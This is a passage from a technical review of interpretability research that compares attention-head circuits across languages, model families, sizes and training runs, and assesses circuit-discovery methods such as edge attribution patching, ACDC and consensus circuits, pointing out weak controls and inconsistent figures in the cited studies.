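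The control matters because a correlation of 0.48 between unrelated tasks shows that some heads are important for almost anything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found even greater overlap in the Gemma-2 models. With one attribution method, the sets of heads and MLP blocks in the circuits for any two of the tasks had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.62, and the sets for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. Finding the same components in two languages is therefore weak evidence of a shared strategy, unless the components also have the same roles or carry the same signals.

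*The Same But Different* also compares two separately trained models with the same architecture, GPT-2 small, trained on English, and a distilled version of CPM, trained on Chinese. Head numbers don't correspond between the two models, so the researchers matched heads by role. Both models had duplicate-token heads, induction heads, S-inhibition heads and name-movers, arranged in much the same way.

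One difference was in the heads that lower a name's logit. GPT-2 has negative name-movers, which depend on the S-inhibition heads. CPM instead has a copy suppression head, which reads directly from the duplicate-token heads and lowers the logit of the repeated name. CPM also did worse on the task, ranking the right name above the other in 84.5% of cases, compared with 99.5% for GPT-2. The right name was CPM's top prediction only 57.5% of the time. Matching heads by role can also hide differences, since two heads with the same role may respond to different signals. Even within GPT-2, head (9,9) responds to different signals.

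In the past-tense task, the researchers used ablation to test whether a difference between graphs affects the answers. The model has to supply the next verb in prompts of the form "Now I walk. Yesterday I also". The verb needs the ending "-ed" in English but stays the same in Chinese. In Qwen2-0.5B, head (19,4) was often active on the English prompts but not on the Chinese ones. The heads that copy the verb, such as (21,3), were active on both.

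Removing the copying heads harmed predictions in both languages. In the model's ranking of next words, the correct past-tense verbs fell by an average of 142 places in English, and verbs fell by 202 places in Chinese. Removing heads (19,4) and (19,5) hardly changed the rank of the correct English verb but raised present-tense verbs by an average of 83 places, so these heads seem to suppress the wrong tense. In Chinese, removing them raised the correct verb by about five places, so they were unnecessary there.

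The MLP blocks from layer 20 onwards showed the clearest difference. Without them, the share of English prompts on which the correct verb was the top prediction fell from 58% to 18%. In Chinese it fell only from about 26% to 24%, a difference of one verb out of 62. The Chinese share started far lower and so had less room to fall, but a drop in proportion to the English one would have left it at about 8%.

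## The same tasks across model families and sizes

Head (6,9) in GPT-2 small is one of the induction heads in the indirect object circuit. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) examines another model with 12 layers of 12 heads, trained on the FineWeb collection of web pages using nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's open-source code for training GPT-2-style models. In that model, (6,9) is the strongest previous-token head, and the induction heads are in layers 7 and 8. Training starts from random weights, so heads with the same number can have different roles in two models, even when the models have the same architecture.

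Franco and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing how each model groups the same prompts. Most other studies match heads by role, relative depth or share of the effect, and each choice can hide something.

Matching heads by role means pairing those that pass the same test, such as attending to the previous token. A test based only on attention can't distinguish a name-mover from a negative name-mover, because both attend to the indirect object. Matching by role also misses any role that has no test, so a model that uses an unfamiliar kind of head will seem to lack part of the circuit.

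Matching layers by relative depth pairs layer 6 of a 12-layer model with layer 12 of a 24-layer model. In each of three models, Xu found one head with extreme attention to the previous token. The head was in layer 6 of the 12-layer nanoGPT model, layer 3 of the 12-layer Pythia-160M and layer 5 of the 24-layer Pythia-410M. Matching by relative depth would miss all of these correspondences.

The third approach counts how many heads researchers must remove to reduce a model's performance by a given amount. It doesn't require matching individual heads between models, but two models could each depend on three heads and use them in entirely different ways.

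### Six training runs of one small model

Xu also trained a model with 51 million parameters six times from different random seeds. The training text consisted of children's stories and a retrieval task, in which the model has to reproduce a secret code stated earlier in the passage. All six models learned the task, and Xu's method identified different heads in each.

In the first run, the method picked four heads in layer 0. Removing them lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from the same layer had no effect. In the second run, it picked four heads in the last two layers, and removing them lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%. Removing the same-numbered heads from the first model had no effect.

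The reverse swap gave a less clear result. Removing the first run's four heads from the second model lowered its accuracy to 25%. Xu concludes that both models use these layer-0 heads, but doesn't report removing other layer-0 heads from the second model, so the drop may not be specific to these four. The second model also scored 66% on harder retrieval prompts, compared with 33% for the first, so differences between runs may affect behaviour.

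A difference between two model families means little if two training runs of the same model would differ as much. None of the studies of larger models below had several training runs to measure that variation.

### Different heads, similar steps in Pythia

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), an early study of one model family, found a good deal of consistency in circuits. It covered Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which share their training data and most of their architecture. Tigges and colleagues traced circuits in the 154 copies of each model that the developers saved during training. They ranked edges with a fast approximation to patching and kept the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance.

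Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head (4,6) became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's performance stayed stable because other heads took over.

To see whether the algorithm changed too, the researchers measured three steps of the indirect object task by path patching:

1. Induction and duplicate-token heads inform the S-inhibition heads.
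2. S-inhibition heads direct the name-movers.
3. Name-movers raise the right name's logit, and copy suppression heads lower the repeated name's logit.

For each step, the effect of ablating the heads with the expected role was divided by the effect of ablating everything that could have influenced the same target. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the ratios stayed fairly stable after the circuit had formed. Pythia-160M lacked duplicate-token heads, which the larger models had.

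This is good evidence that the same steps matter across sizes. However, a ratio of 50% means that half of a step's effect comes from components outside the expected roles, and those components could differ between models. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more nodes (the correlation was 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task), so a larger graph doesn't by itself indicate a different algorithm.

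*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) extends the comparison to 6.9 billion parameters without matching any heads. Its method starts from a logit and divides the credit for it among upstream components, working back through queries, keys, values and MLP neurons until all the credit reaches the input tokens. The Pythia models use the same tokenizer, so their results are directly comparable.

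The researchers traced the subject's logit minus the indirect object's on 100 prompts. Models tend to repeat names they have seen, so each mention of the subject should receive credit for predicting it. If the second mention makes the model less likely to predict that name, that mention should receive less credit. As a control, they used prompts with three different names and traced the logit of the third, which replaces the subject's second mention. The figures are percentages of the total positive credit.

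| Model | Third name (control) | Subject's first mention | Subject's second mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 30.9 | 26.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 19.9 | 48.8 | −18.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 15.5 | 41.3 | −39.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32.5 | 35.1 | 3.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 14.7 | 33.9 | −29.3 |

The second mention loses its credit at every model size. Chen and colleagues suggest that the 2.8-billion-parameter model has a less structured circuit, because the gap between its two mentions is smaller than in the models nearest it in size. But its second mention loses 29 points compared with the control, the same as in Pythia-160M.

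They checked a simpler version of their scores by cutting components' connections on ordinary text. Within each layer, the scores ranked the resulting damage fairly well, with average correlations of 0.72 to 0.96. They did not intervene on the indirect object task, so the table supports only a shared pattern at the level of tokens, which different heads could produce in different models.

### Four tasks in three models

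*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports much less agreement across families. It compares Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. OLMo and OLMoE have similar training data and, apart from the experts, similar architectures.

Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages and measured how often the right answer was still the top prediction. For the indirect object task, the four groups were:

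- **Previous-token heads**, which attend overwhelmingly to the token before.
- **Induction heads**, selected on repeated random tokens.
- **Name-movers**, the five heads that most favour the indirect object over the subject when attending from the last token.
- **S-inhibition heads**, the five with the most attention to the subject among those that clearly favour it over the indirect object.

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. For the last two groups, Xu also reports (in brackets) the average change for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

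| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token | Induction | Name-mover | S-inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 (+2.7) | −33 (−4.4) |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 (−9.6) | −32 (−6.6) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 (−0.5) | +1 (−10.6) |

The most important group of heads is the previous-token heads in Pythia, the S-inhibition heads in OLMo and the name-movers in OLMoE. Removing the previous-token heads probably doesn't just damage Pythia in general, because it had no effect on the model's accuracy in the greater-than task.

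All three models could still be using the same algorithm, with backup heads at different steps. Removing the step with the fewest backups would then do the most harm. Pythia's results fit this account. Removing its name-movers and S-inhibition heads together lowered accuracy by 53 points and took the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47. Xu interprets these late heads as a second route alongside the previous-token heads. But if they were separate routes, the model should have kept working to some extent after losing either one. Removing either group did severe damage, which looks more like two stages of one route.

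The labels also cover more kinds of heads than they do in GPT-2. Xu's test for S-inhibition heads requires only attention to the subject, so it would also select copy suppression heads, which attend to the repeated name and lower its logit directly instead of steering the name-movers. The name-mover test could also select negative name-movers, which might explain why removing the heads labelled name-movers from Pythia improved accuracy. Tigges and colleagues required name-movers to pass a copying test and to help performance, so their finding that name-movers and copy suppression heads are important in Pythia doesn't necessarily conflict with Xu's.

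Accuracy is particularly hard to interpret for OLMoE. The model ranks the right name above the other on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% of prompts some other word ranks above both names. The 26-point gain in accuracy from removing previous-token heads may therefore mean only that an unrelated word came first less often. Removing the S-inhibition heads hardly changed accuracy, but it lowered the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. By logit difference, the measure Wang and colleagues used for GPT-2, these heads are very important, which makes OLMoE look more like OLMo.

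Xu repeated the procedure on three more tasks. In the second, the model continues a sequence such as the days of the week. In the third, it reads where two people live and names one person's city. For each task, Xu selected five heads with an attention pattern that seemed relevant, and also tested the previous-token heads.

| Task | Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
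| Greater-than | Task heads | −69 | −1 | −5 |
| Greater-than | Previous-token | 0 | −0.2 | −6 |
| Sequences | Task heads | −38 | −81 | −2 |
| Sequences | Previous-token | −28 | Not given | −58 |
| Names and cities | Task heads | +37 | −27 | −9 |
| Names and cities | Previous-token | −6 | −32 | −38 |

The three models differ most clearly on the greater-than task. All three start at 99.6% accuracy, and removing random heads from the same layers has almost no effect on any of them. Only Pythia fails without the five heads that attend to the starting year. The same kind of head also contributes in OLMo and OLMoE, where removing it lowers the gap between the logits of valid and invalid years by about 2.0 and 2.3 respectively, from roughly 5 in each. The remaining gap is large enough for both models to keep giving the right answer.

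OLMo's large drop on sequences is weaker evidence because all five heads were in layer 0, where removing random heads also lowered accuracy, by an average of 57.5 points. For names and cities, removing the selected heads from Pythia raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, so those heads had been hurting performance. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token and secondarily to the cities.

Xu concludes that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share the same main group of heads with a comparable effect. That seems too strong, since on names and cities the previous-token heads are the main group in both OLMo and OLMoE, with effects of 32 and 38 points. Xu also proposes that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for many tasks, a hypothesis based on three tasks in a single such model.

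### Why one study says GPT-2 fails the task

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* also states that GPT-2 small, which it calls "GPT-2 124M", can't do the indirect object task. In its tests, the model's top prediction was the right name on 13% of prompts, and the model ranked the right name above the subject on only 57%. Wang and colleagues report that the model ranked the right name above the subject on 99.3% of prompts.

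The prompts don't seem to explain the gap. Xu's 500 prompts all use the wording "When … and … went to the …", as does the standard example from the original study, and both studies included both name orders. Stricter scoring explains why 13% is lower than 57%, but not why 57% is lower than 99.3%, since those two figures measure the same thing.

The most likely explanation is that these are different models. The companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, lists Xu's "GPT-2 124M" as the nanoGPT model trained on FineWeb, in which head (6,9) has a different role than it does in OpenAI's GPT-2 small. If the second paper also uses the nanoGPT model, its low score doesn't contradict the earlier results. It would show that two models with the same architecture and size can differ in whether they can do the task at all.

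### Grouped-query attention

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the type of attention affects circuits more than model size does. The Pythia models use standard multi-head attention, in which each head has its own queries, keys and values. The Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, which saves memory by having several query heads (six or seven in these models) share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head.

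Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with those that seemed most important, until performance had fallen by 80%. The table gives the number of removals. The factual prompts, such as "The capital of France is", cover facts that all the tested models in a family knew.

| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
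| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates each circuit in one or two heads, although the two larger Qwen models needed six removals for induction. The count for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B is uncertain because the paper's text gives eight removals and its table gives one. Pythia-160M showed no induction on Venkatesh's induction test, so its removal count for that task has no clear meaning. However, in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu found two induction heads in that model, and removing them lowered accuracy on a similar test from 4.7% to 0.05%.

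A more basic problem is that each removal disables more query heads in Qwen than in Pythia, because Venkatesh removed a whole key-value head at a time in Qwen, which disables all the query heads that share it. The five most important heads for the indirect object task in Qwen2.5-1.5B were (0,6) to (0,10), which all share one key-value head. Counted in query heads, the Qwen models needed six or seven for this task and the Pythia models two to five. For induction, six removals in Qwen2.5-7B could disable up to 42 query heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. Only factual recall still shows a large difference after this correction.

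Even that difference may not reflect a circuit for recalling facts. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B each have a key-value head in layer 0 that mattered most for both factual recall and the indirect object task. Removing that head may damage the model's early processing of any text. Venkatesh's control for the indirect object task removed random heads from middle layers, which did no harm, but Xu's results in OLMo show that removing random heads from layer 0 can be far more damaging. A better control would remove other key-value heads from layer 0 and also measure the effect on ordinary text.

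The low starting scores also make percentage damage hard to interpret, because there is so little performance to lose. Pythia-1.4B had a logit difference of only 0.41 on the indirect object task, whereas Xu measured 4.00 in Pythia 1B.

The design also can't separate the effect of attention type from the other differences between the two families. Venkatesh acknowledges that their training data, tokenizers and training methods differ. The factual prompts differed too, with sentences to complete for Pythia and questions for Qwen. Isolating the effect of attention type would require training otherwise identical models with and without shared keys and values, ideally several of each.

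### Comparing two numbers in six models

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, offer indirect evidence about attention type, because all six of their models use grouped-query attention. Each model correctly answered at least 98% of questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". They then patched single heads at the last token, inserting the output from a prompt whose answer is yes into a run with the two numbers swapped. An effect of 1 would fully restore the preference for "Yes".

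| Model | Layers | Strongest head | Its effect | Effect of second-strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | (17,1) | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | (24,5) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | (22,5) | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | (18,15) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | (15,4) | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | (25,8) | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models concentrate the comparison in one or two heads, while Llama and Gemma spread it over many. The figures support this for Gemma, but Llama's strongest head has a slightly larger effect than Qwen2.5-7B's and stands out more from the second-strongest head in its model.

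The researchers also plotted the residual stream along its two directions of greatest variation to see where the answer first becomes visible. In the Qwen models, prompts with different answers separated only after the layer with the strongest head. In the other models, they separated well before the strongest head, by layer 13 in Llama and layer 18 in Gemma. The researchers infer that the Qwen heads create the signal, whereas those in Llama and Gemma pass on or amplify an existing one.

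Matching by relative depth would have hidden this contrast, because Gemma's strongest head is about 60% of the way through the network, as in several of the Qwen models. But a signal can be present outside the two directions of greatest variation. In Qwen2.5-3B, path patching showed that head (20,12) feeds both of the strongest heads in layer 24, so useful information was available at least four layers earlier. A classifier trained on the whole residual stream would better test when the answer first appears.

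The path patching results support a shared structure within the Qwen family. In both Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, one earlier head feeds the two strongest heads, which influence separate neurons promoting "Yes" and "No". The researchers did not trace such paths in Llama or Gemma because they found no clear set of heads to start from. The difference between the families therefore partly reflects where they could apply path patching.

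### Shared edges in arithmetic circuits

Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) report in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* that circuits for modular arithmetic are 52 to 82% similar across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. The circuits' nodes are transcoder features, which they matched between models by how strongly their activations correlate. They measured similarity as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined (the Jaccard similarity).

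The range in the text doesn't match the paper's table, where the arithmetic scores run from 0.68 to 0.82. In the table, 0.52 is the score for Pythia and Llama on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Across all tasks, the scores run from 0.38 to 0.82.

The highest similarity score, 0.82, is also hard to reconcile with the sizes of the circuits. The arithmetic circuit has 3,412 edges in Llama-7B and 8,923 in Llama-70B. Even if every edge in the smaller circuit matched an edge in the larger one, the similarity would be only 3,412 / 8,923, or 0.38. The calculation must have used different sets of edges or merged some of them, for instance by matching several features in one model to a single feature in the other.

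Other choices could also raise the scores. Correlation matches features that respond to the same inputs, regardless of their downstream effects, and the paper gives no baseline score for unrelated circuits. The circuits also leave out attention heads, so comparing them can't show whether the models move the numbers between tokens in the same way. Uddin and colleagues tested each circuit separately by ablation. Running only the circuit preserved 97% of the full model's accuracy in GPT-2 small and 82% in Llama-70B, but these tests don't show that matched edges do the same job in two models.

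### Which differences have support from interventions

The best-supported difference is on the greater-than task, where Pythia 1B depends on five heads far more than OLMo or OLMoE does. Xu's ablations also show that the models differ in which groups of heads they can do without on the indirect object task. All three models may still go through similar steps, so the evidence for different dependencies on heads is stronger than the evidence for different strategies.

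Venkatesh's comparison of attention types also uses ablation, but the removals are too unequal to support its main claim. For number comparison, patching shows that Gemma relies less on any single head than the Qwen models do. The claim that the signal appears earlier in Llama and Gemma comes from plots of activations. Similarity scores are used to compare the arithmetic circuits, but no intervention tests the comparison itself.

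The evidence for similarity is strongest within model families, where path patching supports shared steps among Pythia models and between two Qwen models. None of these experiments tests whether a component or signal from one model can perform the same function in another. The next section covers transfer tests between circuits.

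## Whether different graphs mean different computations

One test of whether two circuits carry out the same computation is to run each on the prompts that produced the other. Two studies did this in 2026 and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared 136 pairs of circuits for variants of the same task. In 93 pairs, at least one circuit did worse on the other variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than the study's allowance for noise. The researchers see this as evidence that models can use several mechanisms for one task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared 75 circuits for copying a sequence and found no reliable difference in what they compute, although their edges differed considerably.

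A third study, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, bears on the reverse question of whether similar graphs imply a shared strategy. Weighing these results requires knowing how the methods select edges and how much the selected edges vary by chance.

### Edge attribution patching

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between components if the query, key and value inputs of each head count separately, so patching them one by one is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

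score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · g

where zᵤ is what u writes on the original prompt, z′ᵤ is what it writes on an altered prompt, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. The gradient measures how the loss responds to tiny changes, but patching can make a large change. Suppose the right answer's logit rises one for one with a component's output until the output reaches 5, and then stays flat. If the output is 10 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, patching lowers the logit by 5. But the gradient at 10 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

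*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) fixed this with integrated gradients, which ACC++ also uses. Its method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts' token embeddings. With five steps, the component's output in the example might be 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.4 and the estimated drop is 4, close to the true value of 5.

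The researchers then build a circuit from high-scoring edges. In GPT-2 small, EAP and EAP-IG circuits both shared many components with circuits from patching studies, but the EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better on many tasks. Hanna and colleagues conclude that measuring overlap cannot replace measuring faithfulness.

The study of task variants mainly uses EAP-IG, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses it as one of two methods. The copying study mainly uses ACDC, which patches edges directly. In all but the smallest model, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99% for ACDC circuits with the same number of edges.

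### How much circuits vary by chance

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half the average effect, and with EAP's estimates it often exceeded the average. Selecting the top edges amplifies this variation, because a slight change in score can move an edge across the cut-off.

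The researchers then drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset, choosing prompts at random with replacement, and found a new circuit for each sample. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that similarity share 72% of their edges. The similarity was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The lower similarity for bootstrap samples is surprising, since two of them should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. Other differences in the set-up may contribute.

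Changing the settings can have a larger effect. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, researchers varied how they combined scores across prompts and which activations they patched in. One version gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave one of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges, for a similarity of 0.086, yet each circuit's prediction matched the full model's on about 80% of prompts.

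Averaging over a dataset reduces the noise, but a circuit for one prompt doesn't get this benefit. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) applied EAP-IG to single indirect object prompts in GPT-2 small and kept 1,000 edges. These circuits recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a circuit for the whole dataset recovered about 65%. Wu and Barez attribute the low recovery to noisy gradients and to EAP-IG scoring each edge separately, although edges can have different effects in combination.

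They propose best-of-N sampling. For each prompt, they typically generate nine paraphrases, build a circuit from each of the ten versions, test all ten circuits on the original prompt and keep the best. They also changed the faithfulness score to

faithfulness = 1 − min(|full model − circuit| / |full model − altered prompt|, 1)

where each term is a performance score, such as a logit difference. If the full model scores 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, circuits that score 3 and 5 both get a faithfulness of 0.75. The usual formula would give the second circuit 1.25, even though it is just as far from the model.

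On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the best circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) had an average faithfulness of 0.6. Plain EAP-IG needed 200,000 edges to do as well. Some of the improvement may be luck, because the method selects and grades each circuit on the same prompt. In a separate test on 32 prompts that elicit gender stereotypes, Wu and Barez removed gender-related features they had found through the circuits. Using the best circuit for each prompt reduced the bias by 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for the worst, so the score does seem to reflect a real difference between circuits.

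Even the circuits for one prompt vary widely. Wu and Barez compared 500-edge circuits found from one indirect object prompt and its paraphrases with a 500-edge circuit for the whole task. Only 66 edges appeared in all of them.

### Consensus circuits

A consensus circuit keeps the components that appear in at least a share P of the circuits for individual prompts. Suppose that four prompts have these circuits:

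| Prompt | Components |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, D |
| 3 | A, B, E |
| 4 | A, C, F |

With P at 50%, the consensus circuit is A, B and C. It contains all of the first prompt's circuit and two thirds of each of the others, so the average reuse is 75%. With P at 75%, only A and B remain, and reuse falls to 58%. With P at 100%, only A remains and reuse is 33%.

Like a summed graph, a consensus circuit can hide separate strategies. If the model uses each of two routes on half of the prompts, a threshold P of 50% merges the routes into one circuit, and any higher threshold removes both.

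*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied this procedure to 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and indirect object identification. Its five main models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The units were either whole components (heads and MLP blocks) or single MLP neurons. For each prompt, the paper scored the units with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), and took the top 10%. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves credit from layer to layer.

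To measure how specific a circuit was, they compared how much ablating a task's own circuit damaged that task with how much ablating the other tasks' circuits damaged it on average. The table shows the results with P at 50%.

| Units and method | Median reuse | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
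| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are therefore much the same across prompts and even across tasks, while neuron circuits are specific to a task but vary between prompts within it. If every difference between neuron circuits meant a different strategy, a model would need almost as many strategies as prompts. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B gave similar results to neurons.

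In the Gemma models, the lack of specificity is nearly inevitable. Gemma-2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10% of the components has 23. More than 90% of the components in the Gemma circuits from EAP-IG were MLP blocks. If all 23 were MLP blocks, any two such circuits would share at least 20 of them.

Components that appeared in one task's circuit but not the other's were not very specific to that task either. Ablating them usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as their own. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when these components were ablated from its circuit, while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

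The scoring method affected the circuits more than the task did. Component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average similarity of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. Someone comparing graphs from two methods could therefore conclude that the strategies differ, even though the model and task are the same.

The researchers also followed OLMo-2-1B through training. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. Because the model's accuracy was near chance for most of training, they could not tell whether the components shared across prompts were also the ones the model needed.

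### Testing circuits on variants of a task

The study of task variants used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its 32 variants cover indirect object identification, addition, sequence completion and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists what is in several boxes, such as medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then leaves the model to complete a sentence about the contents of one box, such as D. The variants change the number of items, the wording, the position of the queried item or the kind of label.

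For each variant, the researchers found a circuit with the top 5% of edges and tested it on the other variants of the same task. On each one, they compared its faithfulness with that of the tested variant's own circuit. They counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall exceeded a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the 200 test prompts. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
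|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

One-way transfer could mean that one variant needs everything the other needs and more, so the researchers treat only the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction as strong evidence of distinct mechanisms. Overlap between the circuits would not have predicted these categories well. The median similarity was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

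The noise floor is probably too low, because it comes from resampling the test prompts while keeping the circuit fixed. Finding the circuit again from new prompts could give different edges and a different score. In GPT-2, the circuit found on BABA prompts scored 0.85 on a mixture of ABBA and BABA prompts, while the circuit found on the mixture scored 0.73. A shortfall of 12 points is therefore weak evidence of a different mechanism. In three of the seven two-way failures, the shortfall in at least one direction exceeded the floor by two points or less.

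The best-supported case of different graphs reflecting different computations comes from replacing the names in GPT-2's prompts with "Person X" and "Person Y". The circuit found on names fell 27 points short when tested on letters, and the one found on letters fell 13 points short when tested on names. Both shortfalls were nearly 30 points when the researchers chose edges by patching them directly. The mechanisms could plausibly differ because the letter prompts end in "Person", which has already appeared three times, each time before a letter, and induction heads could use that pattern.

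The same study tested the ABBA and BABA prompts whose graphs formed separate clusters in GPT-2. The table shows faithfulness first for circuits found with EAP-IG, then for circuits found with direct patching.

| Circuit found on | Tested on ABBA | Tested on BABA |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.59 / 0.87 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
| BABA | 0.55 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 0.94 |

The BABA circuit works about as well on ABBA prompts as the ABBA circuit does, but the ABBA circuit does much worse on BABA prompts. This suggests that the two orders share much of their mechanism and that BABA needs additional edges. However, the test keeps or removes whole edges, regardless of the directions of the signals they carry. If head (9,9) receives opposite signals along the same edges in the two orders, as the earlier comparison suggests, both circuits can include those edges and the test would not detect the difference.

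### Grouping prompts before finding a circuit

A circuit can also be faithful to a dataset that mixes two mechanisms. The researchers showed this with pairs of unrelated tasks. In GPT-2, a circuit for sequence completion scored −0.47 on the indirect object task, worse than replacing every edge with values from the altered prompt. A circuit for the indirect object task scored 0.24 on sequence completion. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. Almost all of its edges were also in at least one of the separate circuits.

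Between 88 and 99% of the edges in such mixed circuits came from the single-task circuits, across models, methods and mixing proportions. The effect was not universal. With EAP in Llama, the circuit for a mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

The researchers therefore propose grouping the examples before averaging their scores. The version in their main experiments has four steps:

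1. Score every edge separately for each example.
2. For each example, keep the smallest set of edges that carries 99% of the total attribution.
3. Compress these sets to 20 numbers per example with principal component analysis, then group the examples with k-means, which puts each example in the group with the nearest average.
4. Find one circuit for each group, using the ordinary method.

On mixtures of different tasks, every group contained examples from only one task. For each of the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in either direction, the method put most examples of the two variants in different groups. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits worked on clearly different sets of examples, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random groups gave a visible boundary in two pairs.

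For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. In these tests, the researchers also set the number of groups equal to the number of variants, which would be unknown in a new dataset. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, and the same caution applies to clusters of ACC++ graphs.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

The copying study gives the model five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and the model has to predict the target. The rule is the same in all five conditions, but the words differ in how often they occur in Pythia's training data. Four conditions each use words from one frequency band, and the fifth, a control, mixes the bands in proportion to frequency. With three fresh sets of prompts for each condition and five Pythia models, this gives 75 circuits.

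ACDC considers edges one at a time and removes an edge if replacing its contents barely changes the output. If two routes can do the same job, it can remove the first one it tries but must then keep the second. A small difference between prompts can decide which route it keeps, so two runs may give different circuits even if the model always uses both routes.

The previous comparison found only a small gap between pairs of circuits from the same band and pairs from different bands. The researchers then tested whether the edges distinctive to a band's circuit help mainly with that band. They started with the edges present in all five conditions, added the edges found for only one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy on each condition.

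| Pythia model | Similarity, same band | Similarity, different bands | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

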